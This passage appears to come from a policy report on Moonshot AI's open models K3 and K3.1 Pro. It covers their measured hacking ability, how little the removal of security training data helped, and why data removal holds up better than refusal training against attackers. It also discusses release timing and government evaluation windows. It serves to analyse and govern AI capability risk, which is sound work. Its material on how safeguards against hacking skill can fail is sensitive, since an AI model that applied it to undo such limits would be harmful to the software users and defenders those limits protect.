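| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, K3.1 Pro solved only two fewer tasks with the material removed, a difference that could easily be luck. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much larger and unlikely to be chance. So further training made the open model far better at hacking, even after Moonshot had tried to limit this ability.

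The removal probably had so little effect for two reasons. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security. Writing an exploit also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the missing skill instead of just undoing the refusal. But K3.1 Pro still solved 81 percent of tasks, so an attacker would have little to teach it.

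Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by saying that, in its own testing, the model scored lower than DeepSeek's open model and closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check these scores because the test is internal. Moonshot's argument would also allow every developer to publish a model slightly weaker than the best one available, so open models could keep getting more dangerous even if they all followed this standard.

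In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, The Indian Express reports. Depending on the final wording, the controls might cover a general model that is very good at finding flaws.

### Could the April report have served as a warning?

The claim about K3 surfaced 80 days before the launch and 91 days before the parameters came out. Security researchers commonly give software makers a similar period, 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it. Defenders could have used the time before the release to search important open-source programs for flaws with existing models and fix what they found, since a stronger model would probably find the same flaws later.

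The claimed size was the most useful detail for evaluators because it suggested that K3 would not fit on the servers that ran K2.6. A testing institute could have reserved larger servers and asked Moonshot for early access. This would have helped the British and American institutes that tested K3 jointly. CAISI says they ran only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. They based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

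No institute, company or agency is known to have prepared for K3 because of the April post. This is understandable, because the post was anonymous and contained nothing about how well K3 could hack, and preparing for every rumour like it would be expensive. But searching for security flaws would have been worthwhile even if K3 had never appeared.

When Moonshot AI launched K3, it promised to publish the parameters by 27 July, which gave outsiders 11 days to test the model through its service before anyone could download it. The two institutes used this time and published their findings within seven days of the launch. Irregular's test of a self-hosted copy and Anzen's audit came after the release, too late to influence it. Moonshot gave similar notice for K3.1 Pro, with 12 days between the launch and its deadline for publishing the parameters.
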